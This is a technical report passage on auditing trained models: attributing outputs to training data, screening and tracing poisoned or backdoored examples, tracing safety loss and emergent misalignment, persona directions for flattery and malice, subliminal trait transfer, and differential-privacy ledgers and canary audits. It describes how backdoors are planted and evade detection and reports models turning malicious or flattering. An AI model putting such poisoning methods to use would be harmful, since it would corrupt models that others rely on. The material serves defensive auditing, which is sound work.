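A method may predict the effect of removing half the data without being able to tell which individual sequences mattered. Testing individual sequences is harder because their effects are so small that random differences between training runs can hide them. Li and colleagues therefore repeated each removal with 50 different seeds. On a task with 1,024 training examples, LoRIF's scores correlated with the measured effects at 0.40, and LoGRA's at 0.36.

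In September 2026, Liu and colleagues reported a test that removes the randomness instead. They trained each of three existing language models on 512 more sequences, in 16 steps. Then they replayed this training 50 times with exactly the same settings, leaving out a different sequence each time, and measured how the loss changed on 64 test texts. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and measured effects, and the time needed to score all 64 texts on one B200 GPU.

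| Method | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW method, all entries | 0.85 in 1,137 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW method, 8,192 entries per selection | 0.76 in 28 s | 0.64 in 103 s | 0.63 in 170 s |
| AdamW method, 512 entries per selection | 0.68 in 10 s | 0.53 in 51 s | 0.44 in 73 s |
| EK-FAC, uncompressed | 0.66 in 17 s | 0.43 in 447 s | 0.40 in 3,444 s |
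| EK-FAC, projected | 0.70 in 15 s | 0.42 in 50 s | 0.30 in 126 s |
| *MAGIC* | 0.83 in 1,265 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.77 in 846 s | 0.28 in 28,026 s | Out of disk space |
| TrackStar | 0.52 in 34 s | 0.33 in 289 s | 0.37 in 368 s |

The compressed form of Deng and colleagues' AdamW method makes ten random selections of entries from each layer's gradient and averages the results. With 8,192 entries per selection, it scored texts at 2.3 per second on GPT-2 and 0.38 per second on OLMo-3-7B. Uncompressed EK-FAC scored 0.02 texts per second on OLMo-3-7B and was less accurate.

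On the two larger models, the AdamW method with 8,192 entries was clearly more accurate than any method that used only the final weights. This is good evidence for keeping the optimizer's moments, although Deng and two other developers of the AdamW method also worked on the comparison. However, storing ten selections of 8,192 entries for each of the example run's 168 matrices would take 55 TB, over a thousand times as much as LoRIF's smallest version.

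Computing the gradients is fairly quick. dattri-LLM was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. On four H200 GPUs, it processed 299 sequences per second, each 512 tokens long, when calculating plain dot products for a model with 1.5 billion weights. At that speed, it would process the example run's data in about two hours.

These correlations are encouraging, but they were measured after only 16 steps of further training, and small changes have far more time to grow over a full pretraining run. The 50 removed sequences were also chosen at random, so the test provides little evidence about the few top-ranked sequences, which are usually the ones an auditor cares about.

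### Form or content?

An auditor who wants to know why a bank's assistant recommended an unsuitable mortgage might find that the top-ranked training examples are polite letters about parking permits. The letters may have influenced the answer's tone, but they don't explain the advice. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (September 2026) suggests that this problem could be common.

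The researchers took questions from five benchmarks, including trivia, school mathematics and predicting the output of code, and rewrote each benchmark's questions in seven answer formats. In two formats the answer was a judgement such as "True" or "Yes", in four it was a choice among labelled options, and in one it was written in JSON, a structured data format. The researchers could then change the task while keeping the format, or change the format while keeping the task.

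They then compared the gradients of the answers, using a dataset of 64 examples for each combination of benchmark and format. Gradients vary a good deal even within one dataset, which lowers the average similarity between two datasets. To correct for this, they divided that average by √(c_A c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average similarities within datasets A and B. For example, if the average similarity is 0.08 between the datasets and 0.2 within each, the corrected similarity is 0.4.

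Gradients from different tasks with the same type of answer had a corrected similarity of about 0.4, compared with about 0 for the same task with different types of answer. So a mathematics question answered with "B" had a gradient more like that of a trivia question answered with "C" than that of the same mathematics question answered in JSON. The pattern held for models with 1 to 13 billion weights from four families, and it appeared early in pretraining.

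The researchers also examined the fine-tuning data that LESS had selected for three benchmarks. For a multiple-choice benchmark, examples with single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the full collection.

The scores may still be correct. A model that has learned to answer with a letter gives "B" a higher probability, so the examples that taught it this format did influence the answer. The paper notes that data in the right format often improves benchmark results, and it disputes only that similar gradients imply similar tasks. But scores that reflect format are still a serious problem for an auditor, who usually wants to explain why the model chose B over C. Attributing the difference between the losses on the two answers may help, since much of the format's effect should then cancel out.

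The study also measured plain gradient similarity, without the Hessian, and did not test influence functions. If many examples share a format, the training gradients should be strong in the directions associated with it, and the inverse Hessian used in influence functions shrinks those directions. Influence functions may therefore depend less on form than these results suggest. The study covered only question answering in English.

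### Choosing a more stable layer

In October 2026, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, proposed a correction called CIGA. They reworded each target example in five ways without changing its meaning, then measured how the training update it would cause differed between versions. For every layer, they calculated

score = size of the updates − 0.7 × variation between versions

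with both quantities standardised across layers. CIGA compares gradients only in the layer with the highest score, which was always near the middle of the model. It then combines this ranking with a second one that compares the meaning of the texts, using a separate language model.

The existing methods were unstable under rewording. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the lists that LESS selected for a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights overlapped by an average of only 23% between wordings. The overlap is the number of examples in both lists divided by the number in at least one. CIGA raised it to 49%. Averaged over five benchmarks, the overlap was 58% for CIGA and 48% for LESS, and most of the improvement came from using a single layer. On a smaller Qwen model, the average was 49% for CIGA and 40% for LESS, though LESS was more stable on one benchmark.

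Storing only one layer's gradients would reduce LoRIF's 43 GB for the example run to less than 2 GB, but a developer may not be able to choose the right layer in advance. The best layer differed between benchmarks, and nobody knows before training which outputs an auditor will want to explain.

A stable ranking can also be wrong, since a method that returned the same list for every question would have an overlap of 100%. CIGA's comparison of meanings probably makes the ranking more stable, but texts with similar meanings did not necessarily cause the output. When Gu and colleagues trained new models on the selected data, the average benchmark results were 1 to 2 percentage points better than with randomly chosen data. This shows that CIGA is useful for choosing training data, but it doesn't show that CIGA can find the examples behind a particular answer.

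Neither paper removed the top-ranked examples from a finished model's training data to see whether its answers changed. To compare the effects of format and subject on an answer, someone would have to retrain the model twice, once without examples that share the answer's format and once without examples on the same subject. An auditor with an execution log, the checkpoints and the data could do this for a single suspicious answer.

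## Which records help to find poisoned training data?

People who poison training data usually try to make the poisoned examples look ordinary. Developers can look for these examples by screening or tracing. *Screening* takes place before or during training, when nobody has seen the model do anything wrong, so developers can only search for examples that differ from the rest. *Tracing* starts from a known failure and works back to the examples that caused it.

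Screening uses activations or losses for every example, and the developer can discard these after deciding which examples to remove. Tracing requires the model that failed, the input that caused the failure and the data that the model trained on. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Poison Forensics* that an attacker may break into a server after screening but before training. A saved copy of the screened dataset would then lack the poisoned examples. An execution log that includes a hash of each example's text would at least show that the data had changed.

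Papernot suggested a simple way to screen data for models that keep learning from new batches. For each batch, the program trains a candidate model and compares it with the current one on examples held back for testing. If performance changes a lot, the program discards both the candidate and the batch. This forces an attacker to work gradually, but a backdoor would probably pass, because it hardly affects performance on ordinary examples.

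### Outliers among the activations

A typical backdoor attack on an image classifier puts a trigger on pictures of one thing and labels them as another. If planes with a small mark carry the label "bird", the network learns two ways to recognise a "bird", by the features of real birds and by the mark. Two screening methods from 2018 search the activations for this difference. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proceed as follows:

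1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. Compute the activations of a late layer for every training example and group them by label.
3. Subtract the group's average from each activation.
4. Find the direction in which the resulting vectors vary most.
5. Score each example by the square of its position along that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the expected maximum number of poisoned ones, and train a new network on the rest.

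Suppose five pictures labelled "bird" have the activations (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (5, 0). Their average is (1, 0), and subtracting it gives (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (0, 0), (−2, 0) and (4, 0). These vectors vary most in their first number. Squaring that number gives scores of 1, 1, 0, 4 and 16, so the last picture is the most suspicious.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In their main experiments, adding 250 poisoned images made the network misclassify between 74% and nearly 100% of the test images with the trigger. The method removed all 250 in four of eight cases and missed 57 in the worst case. After retraining, the error rate on images with the trigger was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels failed because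 clean images differ too much from one another.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also group the activations of a late layer by label. They then reduce each activation to ten numbers and split each group into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. When a tenth of the handwritten digits in each class were poisoned, this method separated 99.97% of the examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

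K-means always produces two clusters, even when the data are clean, so someone has to decide whether either is poisoned. One clue is their relative size, because clean classes split fairly evenly, with 70% to 30% the most uneven result, while most classes with 15% poison split into 85% and 15%. A more reliable test is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. The new network gives most genuine birds their original label, but classifies most marked planes as planes.

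Both methods need only the trained network and the labelled data, from which an auditor can recompute the activations. Developers should still keep the examples they remove and a note of where each came from, because these may be the only evidence of who supplied the poisoned data.

### When the poisoned group blends in

Tran and colleagues proved that their method can separate the two groups if

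‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here the two μ are the groups' average activations, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. The rarer the poison, the further apart the two averages must be for the proof to apply. With σ² = 1, the distance must be at least 7.7 when 10% of the class is poisoned and 77 when 0.1% is. The method may still work at smaller distances, but the proof doesn't cover them.

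Attackers can also make poisoned examples hard to separate from clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers have this effect. Shan and colleagues describe an attack whose trigger works only on certain kinds of pictures, so the poisoned examples can't be separated from clean ones by their activations.

A network can respond to a trigger that nobody planted, in which case there may be no poisoned examples to find. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) generated triggers for normally trained networks and tested whether activation clustering could detect images that carried them. The scores for sets with and without these images overlapped, and many of the highest scores belonged to clean sets.

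Neither method carries over directly to the example run, whose sequences have no labels to group by.

### How fast the loss falls

A trigger is usually easier to learn than a real object such as a bird, because it looks much the same in every poisoned picture and always goes with the same label. The loss on poisoned pictures therefore tends to fall early in training. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) used this to find suspicious examples in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They trained a network for 20 passes through the data, set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, and later trained the network to unlearn the connection between those examples and their labels.

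For this test, an auditor needs losses from early in the run, or checkpoints from which to recompute them. The final weights are of little use because the loss is low on both clean and poisoned examples by the end of training.

The example run uses each sequence only once, so it produces one loss per sequence rather than a curve. To get curves, an auditor would have to run all the sequences through several saved checkpoints. With 11 checkpoints, this takes nearly four times as much arithmetic as training, although the results fill only 44 MB.

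The average loss for each sequence is still worth saving, since these losses take up only 4 MB and also help to measure what a model memorised. If many poisoned sequences share a trigger, the later ones should have lower losses than the earlier ones, at least on the tokens that follow the trigger. Averaging the loss over 1,024 tokens may hide this difference. Saving a separate loss for every token would take about 2 GB at 2 bytes each, which is less than the model's weights take up. But a low loss is weak evidence of poisoning by itself, because a model also quickly learns harmless repeated text, such as software licences.

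### From one wrong answer to the examples behind it

Shan and colleagues' tracing method starts with one input that the trained network misclassified, along with the network itself and the entire training set. It is given no information about the type of attack.

Shan and colleagues avoid scoring examples one at a time because poisoning is a group effect, so removing a single example usually changes almost nothing. When they tried influence functions on CIFAR-10, both precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that the method flags) stayed below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

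Their program instead removes groups of innocent examples until only the examples responsible for the failure remain. It first estimates how the network would change if it unlearned each training example. It does this by computing the gradient that would move the network's output for that example towards equal probabilities for all classes, as if the network had learned nothing from it. The calculation covers only the last layer, and in large networks only 1% of that layer's weights. Poisoned examples tend to have similar gradients because they all trained the network to do the same thing.

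K-means then uses these gradients to divide the examples into two clusters. To test a cluster, the program trains the network further so that it forgets that cluster but still classifies the other examples correctly. It considers the cluster innocent if

loss on the wrong answer afterwards ≤ loss on the wrong answer before

The program sets innocent clusters aside, divides the remaining examples again, and stops when it can neither divide nor remove any more.

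In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the average loss on the wrong answer was 0.09 (a probability of about 91%). Forgetting a clean cluster reduced the loss to 0.02 (98%), because poison made up a larger share of the remaining data. Forgetting a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91 (0.1%). The test doesn't have to be very precise to detect such a large difference.

Shan and colleagues traced 1,000 failures for each of nine combinations of attack and dataset. Average precision was at least 98.4% and average recall at least 96.8%. On one GPU, a trace took from 2 minutes for 762 face photographs to 3.5 hours for 2.6 million. They also ran spectral signatures on some of the same attacks. The table gives precision, then recall.

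| Attack | Spectral signatures | *Poison Forensics* |
|---|---|---|
| Mark added to CIFAR-10 photographs | 95.3% / 92.4% | 99.5% / 98.9% |
| Mark optimised for a face recognition network | 93.1% / 89.8% | 99.8% / 99.9% |
| Everyday object worn in face photographs | 43.2% / 67.4% | 99.5% / 97.1% |
| Altered malware with correct labels | 2.1% / 15.1% | 99.2% / 98.2% |

The spectral signatures method was not given the misclassified input, so part of the difference is probably due to that one record. Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the tracing method and disguised their examples. The disguises mostly weakened the attack itself. In one series of tests, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the precision of the trace only fell to 95.9%.

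This method needs the complete training data and the exact input that failed, which the model's operator must have saved. It doesn't need checkpoints, an execution log or stored gradients. All the tests used classifiers, so it is unclear how well the search would work on a large language model, where a harmful answer is a long text rather than one wrong label.

On ImageNet, where a tenth of the training data was poisoned, even 99% precision means wrongly flagging more than a thousand images. An investigator should therefore check how the flagged examples are distributed among suppliers before blaming a supplier. This is possible only if the developer recorded the source of every example.

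In *federated learning*, participants train on their own data and send only changes to the weights, which a server combines. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends poison forensics to this setting, to try to identify the malicious participants. The server never receives the training examples, so an investigator cannot recompute the individual changes if the server discards them after combining them.

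### Why a sample of the data is not enough

After a trace, the developer can remove the poisoned examples and train again. Schoepf (2024) warns in *Potion* that the new model can learn the same trigger from any poisoned examples the search missed. In the attack that used everyday objects, however, Shan and colleagues found that the examples their program missed had contributed very little. Repeating the attack without them reduced its success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when the same number of poisoned examples, chosen at random, were left out.

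For language models, though, a backdoor may survive even if only a few poisoned documents remain in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If an attacker planted 10,000 such documents and an investigator found 97% of them, the remaining 300 would still be more than that. The backdoor in these experiments only made the models produce gibberish, and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents.

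This finding also makes it risky to keep only a sample of the training data. In the example run, 250 poisoned sequences would be 0.025% of the data, or an average of one for every four training steps. A random 1% sample would contain two or three of them on average, and none in 8% of cases. If the dataset were a hundred times larger and the sample still had 10,000 sequences, it would miss all 250 more than 97% of the time. Even finding two or three would hardly help an investigator, because they would be too few to recognise as a group.

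The summary charts that developers normally keep are also unlikely to show a single unusual sequence, because in a batch of 1,000 it barely changes the average loss or the length of the batch gradient.

Storing all the training text is relatively cheap. The example run's 4 GB of text is a third of the size of one full checkpoint. At the same number of bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens would take 60 TB, and a company that can afford to train on that much text can also afford to store it. Where the developer isn't allowed to keep the text, hashes and source addresses still let an auditor check whether a known bad document was in the data, but not search for an unknown one.

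### Tracing a loss of safety

Training data can make a language model less safe without any attacker or trigger. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What's in Your Safe Data?*, trained a model further on 100 harmless examples selected by their gradients. Afterwards, over 70% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 13% for a model trained on 100 random examples. A filter that checks the text for harmful content would probably let the selected examples through.

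*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, October 2026) presented SimpleLoRIF, a faster version of LoRIF that can search large datasets for such examples. SimpleLoRIF keeps LoRIF's two short lists for each weight matrix but computes them only for the last four blocks of the model, and it leaves out the Hessian. In the example run, this would reduce storage from 43 GB to about 7 GB. Reddy and colleagues argue that they can drop the Hessian because they only need to rank the examples, but this is doubtful, because leaving it out made the rankings much worse in Li and colleagues' retraining test.

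Reddy and colleagues first tested their method on a known case. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) had shown that a model trained on insecure code can start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Reddy and colleagues collected harmful answers from two such models and compared their gradients with those of 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. When one example of each kind was picked at random, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

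These comparisons used gradients from the misaligned models. An investigator therefore needs the weights of the model that failed, so a developer who replaces that model with a safer version should keep the old weights.

Reddy and colleagues then used Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. They scored each example by comparing its gradient with those of unsafe answers from another dataset, and removed the 20% with the highest scores. Computing the gradients with a model of 600 million weights took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They trained four larger models on the remaining data, then used an automated attack to try to get harmful answers from them. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

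| Model | All data | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by a language model that judged the text | 20% removed by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The gradient filter did better than judging the text in all four models, usually with little loss of ability on other tasks. This is good evidence that gradients contain information about safety that isn't obvious from the text. Scores from a small model were also useful for larger models from other families. But the improvement was moderate and required removing about 188,000 examples. That is acceptable for screening, but it doesn't identify which documents made the difference.

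Some of the removed examples also look harmless. The filter discarded 39% of WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3, including a refusal to help with an illegal request. Learning to refuse presumably makes a model safer, so this example's high score may reflect its subject more than its effect on the model. In one collection of mathematics problems, failed attempts to run a program were 1.71 times as common among the removed examples as among those kept. Reddy and colleagues call such patterns suggestive and propose testing them by removing only the examples that fit the pattern and training again.

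### Directions for character traits

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used activations to predict how training data would change a model's character. They had a language model answer questions under instructions that either encouraged or discouraged a trait such as flattery or malice. They then subtracted the average activation of the answers given under discouraging instructions from that of the answers given under encouraging ones, which gave a direction for the trait.

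To judge a training example, the program measures how far the activations of the example's answer lie along this direction. It then subtracts the same measurement for the answer the model would have given. If the training answer is at 3.2 on the direction for flattery and the model's own answer is at 1.1, the difference is 2.1, so the example probably pushes the model towards flattery. The average difference over a dataset predicted how much the trait increased after training. DataShield (Reddy and colleagues, 2026) is a similar method that ranks documents along a direction from refusing requests to complying with them.

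An auditor can recompute all of this from the training data and the weights saved just before that stage of training. The method can screen data for a trait if the developer can name it in advance, or trace the trait back to data if someone notices it later. In a trace, though, a high score shows only resemblance, as in other similarity searches.

### Harmless data from a faulty source

Some training data can pass a trait to a model even though nothing in the text relates to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named owls as its favourite animal much more often. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations. Traits generally did not transfer when the two models came from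 different base models.

A human reader, a content filter or a text search would find nothing wrong with these numbers. Gradients might reveal more, since they depend on the model as well as the text. But if every sequence carries a little of the trait, there is no small group of outliers to remove, and the investigator has to suspect everything the first model wrote.

The developer should therefore record which model, and which version of it, generated each training example. If that model later turns out to be faulty, an auditor can use this record to find all the data it produced and every other model trained on them. An auditor usually can't tell from the text alone which model generated it, so the information is lost unless someone saves it when the data are created. A 4-byte identifier for each sequence would add 4 MB to the example run's records.

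## Which records show what a model has memorised or leaked?

Suppose the example run's data include letters from patients, and one patient asks how much of her letter someone could learn from the finished model. An auditor might answer in one of three ways, which require different records. The first is an *upper bound*, a limit on leakage that no attack can exceed. The second is a *lower bound*, which comes from a successful attack and shows that the model leaks at least that much. If the auditor can offer neither, a *ranking* of the letters by risk may still show whether hers is among the most exposed.

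### Training with a known limit

The upper bound comes from differentially private training, and here the developer knows in advance exactly what to log. McMahan, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures*, describe the procedure at each step:

1. Choose each training example independently with probability q.
2. Compute each chosen example's gradient separately. If it is longer than a fixed clipping bound C, shrink it to length C.
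3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation zC to every entry, and divide by the expected number of examples.

Clipping limits how much one example can contribute. With a clipping bound of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8). The noise then hides whether the example contributed at all, and z is the *noise multiplier*.

Noise from a normal distribution can't quite satisfy the definition of differential privacy given earlier, so the guarantee allows a small extra probability δ (delta):

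Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Developers usually set δ well below one divided by the number of examples. For the example run, 10⁻⁷ would be reasonable.

To calculate ε, an auditor needs only the sampling probability, the clipping bound, the noise level and the number of steps. McMahan and colleagues record these values in a *privacy ledger*, adding an entry each time the program draws a sample or computes a noisy sum. For the example run, the ledger would be a few tens of kilobytes. The execution log is more sensitive, because anyone who has its seeds can recompute the noise and subtract it.

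### From the ledger to epsilon

A program called an accountant turns the ledger into ε. The simplest kind adds up the ε of every operation, as *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) explains, but over a thousand steps this greatly overstates the leakage. Better accountants use the *Rényi divergence*, which measures how much the distribution of a step's results changes when one example is removed. It has an adjustable order α, and higher orders give more weight to rare results that would give the example away. Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Private Prediction*, use it because the values for successive steps simply add up. For a whole-number order, the value for one step is

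r(α) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σₖ (α choose k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · exp(k(k − 1) / 2z²)

where k runs from 0 to α. After T steps, the accountant converts the total into

ε = T · r(α) + ln(1/δ) / (α − 1)

This holds for every order, so the accountant tries many and keeps the smallest result. Suppose the example run samples each sequence with probability 0.001 at each of its 1,000 steps, with a noise multiplier of 1:

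| Order α | Total for 1,000 steps | Added by the conversion | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 1.791 | 1.80 |
| 13 | 0.012 | 1.343 | 1.36 |
| 14 | 0.276 | 1.240 | 1.52 |

The smallest ε is 1.36, so ignoring δ, one sequence can make any outcome at most 3.9 times as likely. Chadha and colleagues use a newer conversion formula, which gives an ε of 1.06 for the same ledger. McMahan and colleagues recommended keeping the ledger partly so that developers could recalculate ε as the mathematics improved, which they could not do from the final ε alone.

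The ledger must cover everything the program computes from the private data. Suppose that at each step the program also publishes a second statistic, such as the average loss, with noise equal to that statistic's clipping bound. The two releases together are equivalent to one with a noise multiplier of 0.71, which raises ε from 1.36 to about 3.0. If the ledger omits the second statistic, the calculated ε will still be 1.36.

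The sampling method also matters. The ordinary example run shuffles the data and uses each sequence once, whereas independent sampling would leave out about 37% of the sequences and use some others several times. If the developer kept the single pass and the auditor did not count any privacy gain from shuffling, the same noise would guarantee only an ε of 6.2. A ledger that recorded the batch size but not how the program chose the batch could therefore support a false privacy claim.

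### What the guarantee costs

With a clipping bound of 1 and 1,000 sequences per step, the noise in the averaged gradient is about 0.001 per entry. Over a billion entries, this noise adds up to a vector of length 32. The averaged gradient itself has a length of at most about 1, so the example run would learn almost nothing.

Larger batches reduce the noise. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion weights that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Each of its 100,000 steps used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with a noise multiplier of 0.614. By the same calculation, the noise vector's length is about 0.04 times the clipping bound. The model has an ε of at most 2.0 with a δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, but it scored only 39.1% on HellaSwag, compared with 61.0% for Gemma 3 1B, a comparable model trained without differential privacy. Google says VaultGemma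 performs about as well as models trained without it five years earlier.

Google also tested for memorisation. It took about a million samples of training text, gave each model the first 50 tokens and compared its continuation with the next 50. VaultGemma did not reproduce any of the samples, even when the test allowed a 10% difference, while every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some.

The guarantee covers a single sequence, and Google treats repeated sequences as separate. Its sampling could include the same document up to seven times. The simplest bound for seven copies multiplies ε by seven, from 2 to 14, and an ε of 14 allows an outcome to become 1.2 million times as likely. So the guarantee is much weaker for a patient whose letter appeared on several websites. An auditor can count the copies later if the developer keeps the training data. The auditor would also need the exact number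 of sequences to check ε, and Google's table of training settings doesn't include it.

### Votes as a privacy record

PATE, which Papernot gives as an example of a system that already kept a useful privacy log, protects the data differently. The developer divides the private data among many models, called teachers, and trains each one separately without adding noise. Each teacher then predicts a label for a new input. The program counts the predictions for each label, adds noise to the counts, and returns the label with the highest noisy count. The developer trains another model, the student, on the returned labels. For each of these labels, the log contains the counts before noise was added.

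One patient's file can change the vote of only one teacher. Suppose 250 teachers choose between two labels, and the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 40. If the vote is 240 to 10, noise reverses the result about once in 40,000 times, and changing one vote barely affects that probability. If the vote is 130 to 120, noise reverses the result 43% of the time, and changing one vote can raise this to 44%. The answer from the close vote therefore reveals more about any one file.

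An auditor without the vote counts can calculate an upper bound on ε from the noise level and the number of answers, but has to assume the worst case for each answer. The counts give a tighter upper bound when most teachers agree. They take up only a few bytes per answer, and without them the auditor would need all 250 teachers to vote again. But Chadha and colleagues note that an ε calculated from the votes can reveal something about the private data, so the developer has to add noise to ε before publishing it.

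PATE suits tasks with few possible labels and plenty of data. Dividing the example run's million sequences among 250 teachers would leave 4,000 for each, far too few to train a useful language model from scratch.

### A separate limit for each example

The standard accountant assumes that every gradient reaches the clipping bound, although many are shorter. *Individual accounting* uses the length of each example's gradient. If a sequence in the example run always had a gradient of length 0.2, with a clipping bound of 1, the noise would be five times as large as its contribution. The same calculation would then give the sequence an ε of about 0.05 instead of 1.36.

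*Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (Pollock, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Anvith Thudi and others, which found that many examples in common datasets are much better protected than the standard analysis suggests. The figures for individual examples are still upper bounds on leakage, but only for training that clips gradients and adds noise.

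The calculation needs an example's gradient length at every step where the program could have chosen it, even if it didn't. The example run would have a billion lengths, which take up 4 GB. Storing them is easy, but computing them would require processing all one million sequences at every step. An auditor could instead compute them at 11 saved checkpoints and store the results in 44 MB, but the limits would then be estimates because the lengths may change between checkpoints.

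### How an example's loss changes during training

Most developers train without differential privacy, so their records can't provide an upper bound on leakage. Records of the loss can still help to find the examples most at risk of being memorised or leaked.

A low final loss on an example may mean that the model has memorised it or that the example is easy. Strong membership inference attacks distinguish the two by training many extra models, called shadow models, some with the example and some without. If the models trained without it also give it a low loss, the example is probably easy. Pollock and colleagues used 256 shadow models to run LiRA, one of the strongest attacks, and each took as much computation to train as the original model.

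Pollock and colleagues tried to identify the same vulnerable examples from losses recorded during a single run. Suppose the program records the loss on two images after each of five passes through the data:

| Image | Losses | Middle half of the losses | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical frog | 2.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Unusual frog | 2.4, 2.0, 1.5, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.6 to 2.0 | 1.4 |

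Both images ended with the same loss, but the network took much longer to learn the unusual one, probably because it had to memorise details of that image. The LT-IQR method ranks examples by the *interquartile range* of their losses during training, which is the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles.

The main test used a network trained for 100 passes on 25,000 small photographs. LiRA could confidently identify 2,435 of them as training data, at a threshold that wrongly flagged one in a thousand other photographs. Of the 250 photographs with the largest spread in loss (LT-IQR), 92% were among those 2,435. Choosing 250 by final loss gave 21%, and choosing at random would give about 10%. On two other datasets, LT-IQR scored 94% and 97%. The average loss over the run worked about as well as the spread, so keeping the loss history seems to matter more than the formula used to summarise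 it.

Recording losses that the program had already computed added no measurable training time. The main test computed the losses separately, on images without the random changes made during training, and this added about 19% to training time. Both methods take far less computation than training 256 more models.

However, the method only ranks examples. Even a network that leaked almost nothing would have a top 1% of examples, and Pollock and colleagues found no principled threshold for calling an example vulnerable. They suggest that the average spread might indicate how vulnerable a whole model is, but in their own results for three networks trained on the same dataset, the one with the largest average spread was the least vulnerable to LiRA.

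The example run produces only one loss per sequence, so an auditor would have to compute this history from saved checkpoints. But the program computes that one loss before the model learns from the sequence, so unless the data contain copies, it shows how well the model could predict the text without having seen it. Suppose a sequence's loss was 0.5 above the average just before the model trained on it, but 0.2 below the average under the final model. The model improved much more on that text than on others, which may be a sign of memorisation. Pollock and colleagues' image experiments don't test this comparison.

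A sequence's average loss can hide private details, just as it can hide triggers. If the model memorises a ten-token phone number in a 1,000-token sequence, and the loss on each of those ten tokens falls from 5 to 0.1, the average falls by only about 0.05. Saving the loss for every token would preserve the difference.

### Planted examples

An auditor can get a lower bound by planting *canaries*, which are invented texts, such as a false name followed by a random number, that the model could hardly predict unless it had trained on them. In the standard audit, the auditor trains the model repeatedly, with and without a canary, and checks how often an attacker can tell the difference. This takes well over 100 training runs, according to *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026).

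An audit with *one training run* uses many canaries together. For the example run, it might work like this:

1. Write 1,000 canaries and toss a coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Save all 1,000 texts and the results of the coin tosses, and train the model.
3. Compute the finished model's loss on every canary.
4. Guess that those with the lowest losses were in the data and those with the highest were not, and make no guess about the rest.
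5. Compare the guesses with the saved coin tosses.

If training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, each guess has a probability of at most exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε)) of being right. If 90 out of 100 guesses are right, the auditor can be 95% confident that ε is at least 1.6. This contradicts the developer's claim of 1.36, and the tiny δ in that claim makes practically no difference. The developer may have forgotten to enter a second statistic in the ledger, or the program may not be clipping correctly. The ledger alone would not reveal a clipping error, because it contains only the intended settings.

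A result below 1.36 would not prove the claim, because the attack may have been weak or there may have been too few guesses. Even if all 100 guesses were right, the audit could not establish an ε above 3.5. Chadha and colleagues found a similar gap between audit results and the standard upper bound when they audited PATE. They calculated the exact leakage for particular vote counts and found it was lower than that bound, so part of the gap came from a loose bound rather than weak attacks.

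The record of the coin tosses is essential. The training data might show which canaries the developer included, but not which ones it wrote and left out, which the auditor needs for comparison. The canary texts and toss results take up about 4 MB for the example run. The calculation would be invalid if someone chose the canaries by hand instead of tossing a coin.

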